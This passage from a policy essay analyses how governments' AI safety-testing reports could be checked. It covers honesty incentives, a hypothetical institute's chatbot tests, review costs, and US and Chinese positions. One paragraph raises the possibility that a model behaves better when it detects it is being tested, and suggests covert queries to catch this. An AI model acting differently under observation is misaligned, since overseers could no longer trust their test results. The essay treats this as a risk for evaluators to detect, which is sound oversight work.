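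Mistaken accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose reviewers wrongly accuse one honest government in ten, and each accused government loses the same 50. An honest government then expects to lose 5, and checks have to catch more than 30% of real overstatements to keep honesty worthwhile. The two satellite comparisons that reached opposite conclusions about Venezuela's methane show how easily a reviewer could make such a mistake. Governments should therefore have a chance to answer before a reviewer publishes an accusation.

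The model treats a government as one person who weighs costs and benefits. But the minister who enjoys the praise may have left office by the time reviewers arrive, while the official who wrote the report takes the blame. Protecting officials who refuse to sign a misleading report could then do more to keep reports honest than a larger fine on the country. Some governments will report honestly without any threat, because they need accurate figures to run their own policies.

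### When weakness pays

A government may also want to understate its capacity. If donors give computers, training or money to the countries with the least capacity, a ministry has a reason to leave some of its staff out of the count. The same formula applies here. If understating capacity brings in aid worth 12, and discovery would cost the government 30, reviewers must catch more than 40% of cases to deter it.

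Understatement is often harder to detect than overstatement. A reviewer can test a claim that an institute has 30 staff by asking to meet them. But if the institute reports only 12 because a university pays the other 18, its payroll will match the report, and the reviewer has to find people nobody mentioned. Job advertisements and the names on the institute's publications would help. The ministry might also have an innocent explanation, since countries can reasonably disagree about who counts as staff.

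Camelli and de Mooij want their roadmap to cover both testing and access to computing, with a voluntary trust fund to help pay for access. This makes political sense, because many developing countries care more about access than about testing. But if the fund relied on countries' own accounts of their capacity, it would reward countries for understating that capacity.

Donors could reduce the problem by deciding who qualifies based on figures the recipient doesn't produce, such as national income. They could also pay for things whose use is easy to check, such as native speakers to mark test answers. Governments could publish a single report for all audiences, so that a ministry that told donors it had no experts and investors that it had plenty would have to explain the contradiction.

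### A report from a 30-person institute

Suppose Sarovia's safety institute has grown from 20 to 30 people since its first report on the clinics' chatbot. It can still only send the model questions and read the answers, as any customer can. It can't see the model's internals or training data, or test a version before release.

Its new report makes four main statements.

| Statement | Evidence attached | What a reviewer could verify | What stays secret |
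|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answered 516 of 600 medical questions correctly: 86%, with a 95% interval of 83% to 89% | 150 sample questions, all marks, settings and dates | A random sample of answers and marks | The other 450 questions |
| In 9 of 200 emergencies it failed to send the patient to hospital: 4.5%, with an interval of 2% to 8% | The marking guide and a count of disagreements between doctors | Whether independent doctors agree with the marks | Details that could identify patients |
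| None of 300 attempts got it to explain how to make a certain poison | The types of attempt and the number of each | The logs, and the results of some new attempts | The exact prompts and answers |
| The institute has 30 staff, 11 of whom run tests | Payroll totals and job descriptions | The payroll, and whether staff can run a test | Names and individual salaries |

A reviewer could check the marking from a small sample. If 60 of the 600 marks on the medical questions were wrong, a random sample of 30 answers would include at least one wrong mark about 96% of the time. But the reviewer would need doctors who speak Sarovian and don't answer to the Sarovian government. There may be only a few of them, mostly living abroad, so a panel should find them before the report arrives.

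The result on poison needs the most careful wording, because the institute can state that its attempts failed but not that the chatbot is safe. When none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, and that limit applies only to attempts like the ones the institute made. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chatbot would still withstand all 300 attempts about 22% of the time, yet someone who made 1,000 similar attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

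The report also can't rule out that the model behaves better when it detects a test, or that the supplier treats the institute's account differently from a clinic's. The institute could send some of the questions through an ordinary clinic account and compare the answers, and repeat 50 fixed questions every month to look for unannounced updates. A sudden change in the score would be a reason to ask the supplier whether it had updated the model, although some variation would come from chance.

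Leaving out a bad result would be much harder to detect than a wrong mark. The report accounts for 1,100 questions and attempts, so if the supplier's bill shows 2,600, the reviewer should ask about the other 1,500. They may have been practice runs or part of a test that embarrassed the ministry. The institute could make such questions easier to answer by registering each planned test before running it and later explaining any it had abandoned.

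If one of the attempts to obtain dangerous instructions had succeeded, the panel would need to know only the type of weakness, when the institute warned the supplier, and whether a repeat test still found the weakness. A reviewer allowed to see the working prompt could confirm those facts.

### What would each level of checking cost and catch?

A panel could publish each report and let others look for errors. It could also send reviewers from counterpart institutes in other countries, or employ inspectors with the right to demand records and to choose what they see on visits. None of the proposals gives a budget for all three, so the staff time in the table is an illustration based on simple assumptions.

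| Level | Assumed work per report | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | 3 days to check that it is complete | Missing answers, and claims that contradict public evidence | Bad marking and tests that nobody disclosed |
| Peer review | 5 people for 25 days, including a visit | Wrong marks, poor methods and staff who can't do the work described | Records that the host hides |
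| Inspection | 8 people for 40 days | Many hidden records, missing staff and undisclosed tests | Secrets that the law protects, and well-planned deception |

If 100 countries reported every year, checking all their reports for completeness would take 300 working days a year, a little more than one person could do full time. Reviewing each country every five years would take about 11 full-time people if done by peer review and about 29 if done by inspection. Inspectors would also need secure offices, legal support and computers.

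Publishing the reports costs little, but as with reports on torture, it works best where people can safely contradict the government. Elsewhere, a false report could stay online for years. Publishing them also makes the other two levels more useful, because a nurse who knows the chatbot failed can compare her experience with the official figures and write to the reviewers.

The timetable strongly affects whether peer review deters overstatement. Suppose a visiting team notices 30% of the overstatements in the reports it examines. If it comes every five years and examines only the latest annual report, it catches 6% of all overstatements, and a government in the earlier example would expect to lose 3 and gain 10. If the institute has to keep its records and the team examines all five reports, it catches 30% and the expected loss rises to 15. Keeping old test logs would be far cheaper than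 sending a team every year.

Inspectors would find more, but governments would have to give them a legal right to enter and see records. Few are likely to do that for a report on medical chatbots. Governments might accept inspections after a serious incident, or for the few laboratories that develop the most powerful models.

### Would inspectors learn too much?

A foreign inspector who examines a government's test of a model might learn how to break the model's safeguards, build a similar model or attack a computer network. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to obtain nuclear secrets, and that a standards body could leak technical knowledge in the same way.

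They reply that international staff would stay away from the companies. National regulators would inspect the laboratories in their own country, and the international organisation would certify the regulators. It could check, without seeing any models, that a regulator has qualified staff, examines every model above the agreed threshold and acts on what it finds. Tests for bias would usually need no secret information.

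This protects secrets but leaves the most dangerous systems for their home governments to check. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to an elevator company's and said that a sign from the building's owner might be less convincing. A reviewer who sees only a regulator's procedures has to trust the regulator about the result. For some tests, two governments that already share intelligence could repeat each other's work and publish a joint statement, but a rival might not believe either one.

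Military AI would largely stay outside any such scheme. Schwab and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a defence rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. A government could at least report that it has rules on military AI and name the body that enforces them. Reviewers would then know whom to ask, though they still couldn't judge the quality of the rules.

### Could small countries afford it?

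A report that takes three people four months uses one person-year, which is about 3% of the annual staff time of a 30-person institute and 20% of a five-person one. A small country that already lacks testers could spend much of its budget on the report.

Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed international organisation could monitor companies for any state that asked. Such a state would not have to set up a technical agency, update it as standards change or protect its data from hackers. Its own courts and ministries would still impose any penalties. A country whose computer systems are easy to hack might keep companies' secrets safer this way.

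Aviation offers a good example of this kind of help. In 2016, an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety concern, which showed the countries that could help what to offer. ICAO staff and specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local officials, and France, the UK and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. If the same organisation monitored Sarovia's companies and certified Sarovia, a bad certificate would partly be a judgment on its own staff. Trager and colleagues would assign the two jobs to different parts of the organisation, which would help, but an outside reviewer would help more. Small countries could also begin with a short report on the two or three AI systems their citizens use most.

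### Would governments learn to score well?

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and colleagues, 2021) identifies two common ways certification fails. An organisation may earn the certificate without adopting the practices it promised, or it may adopt them without achieving their purpose. Governments could fail in both ways. A ministry might appoint an AI inspector who never inspects anything, or its inspectors might check hundreds of harmless office tools while the clinics' chatbot gets worse.

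Random checks would help with the empty appointment. Suppose a form has 25 indicators and reviewers thoroughly verify five of them, chosen at random after the government submits the form. One false answer then has a 20% chance of being caught, which is the break-even point when b is 10 and c is 50.

The penalty must also grow with the number of false answers. Two false answers would bring the government 20, and reviewers would find at least one of them about 37% of the time. If the penalty stayed at 50 however many they found, the expected loss would be about 18, so the government would do better by giving two false answers than one. If the penalty were 50 for each false answer found, and reviewers verified six indicators instead of five, the government would expect to lose more than it gained from any number of false answers.

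Such penalties would not stop a government from doing useless work and reporting it truthfully. The International AI Organization would therefore assess whether a country's oversight produces defined outcomes, much as the FATF judges countries' work against money laundering on 11 outcomes. In Sarovia, reviewers could ask doctors to retest the chatbot and check whether the ministry had acted on earlier failures. Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising criteria that stay useful for a long time and updating the technical ones as AI changes. Governments would then gain less from training staff only to pass last year's test.

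### What if the United States or China refused?

On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected attempts to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. On the same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them.

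The US had already moved in this direction in June, when Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, rejected a global governance framework and promoted "innovation sovereignty" instead, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. By this he meant partnerships among free-market economies that help companies and researchers invent new technology. The US centre nevertheless remains in the Network and helps write its testing methods. The administration seems much more willing to cooperate on measurement with a few chosen countries than to let a UN body review its policies.

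China's position is friendlier to the UN but does not settle who would check governments' reports. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China Daily (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the country would work with others through the UN on major questions of AI governance. But China had not joined the September call by 25 September.

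China also strongly emphasizes sovereignty. In July it submitted a position paper on cyber governance to a UN meeting, and *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presents that paper as a call for equal sovereignty over AI. In October foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said every country had the right to a development path suited to its own conditions, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). He was answering a question about a progress report China had published on its plan to help other countries build AI capacity. China is therefore willing to report on its AI policies when it chooses the subject, but none of these statements commits it to letting foreign reviewers check a report or visit a Chinese laboratory.

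The threat of losing market access would be weak against either country. The threat works in aviation because an airline that can't land in the United States loses valuable passengers. If Kenya or Finland banned products made with American AI, its companies would lose many of the best models, while American developers would still have their home market. Such a ban would be very expensive even for the EU. Trager and colleagues expected their plan to work best if most large markets took part, and suggested that a smaller group could start and admit others later.

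Without permission from Washington or Beijing, a smaller group of governments could still review one another's laws, and their institutes could test American and Chinese models once they were on sale. Kenya, for example, could report next year on how well both countries' chatbots handle mobile-money scams in Kiswahili. But it could report on a model still in training only if the company agreed to show it.
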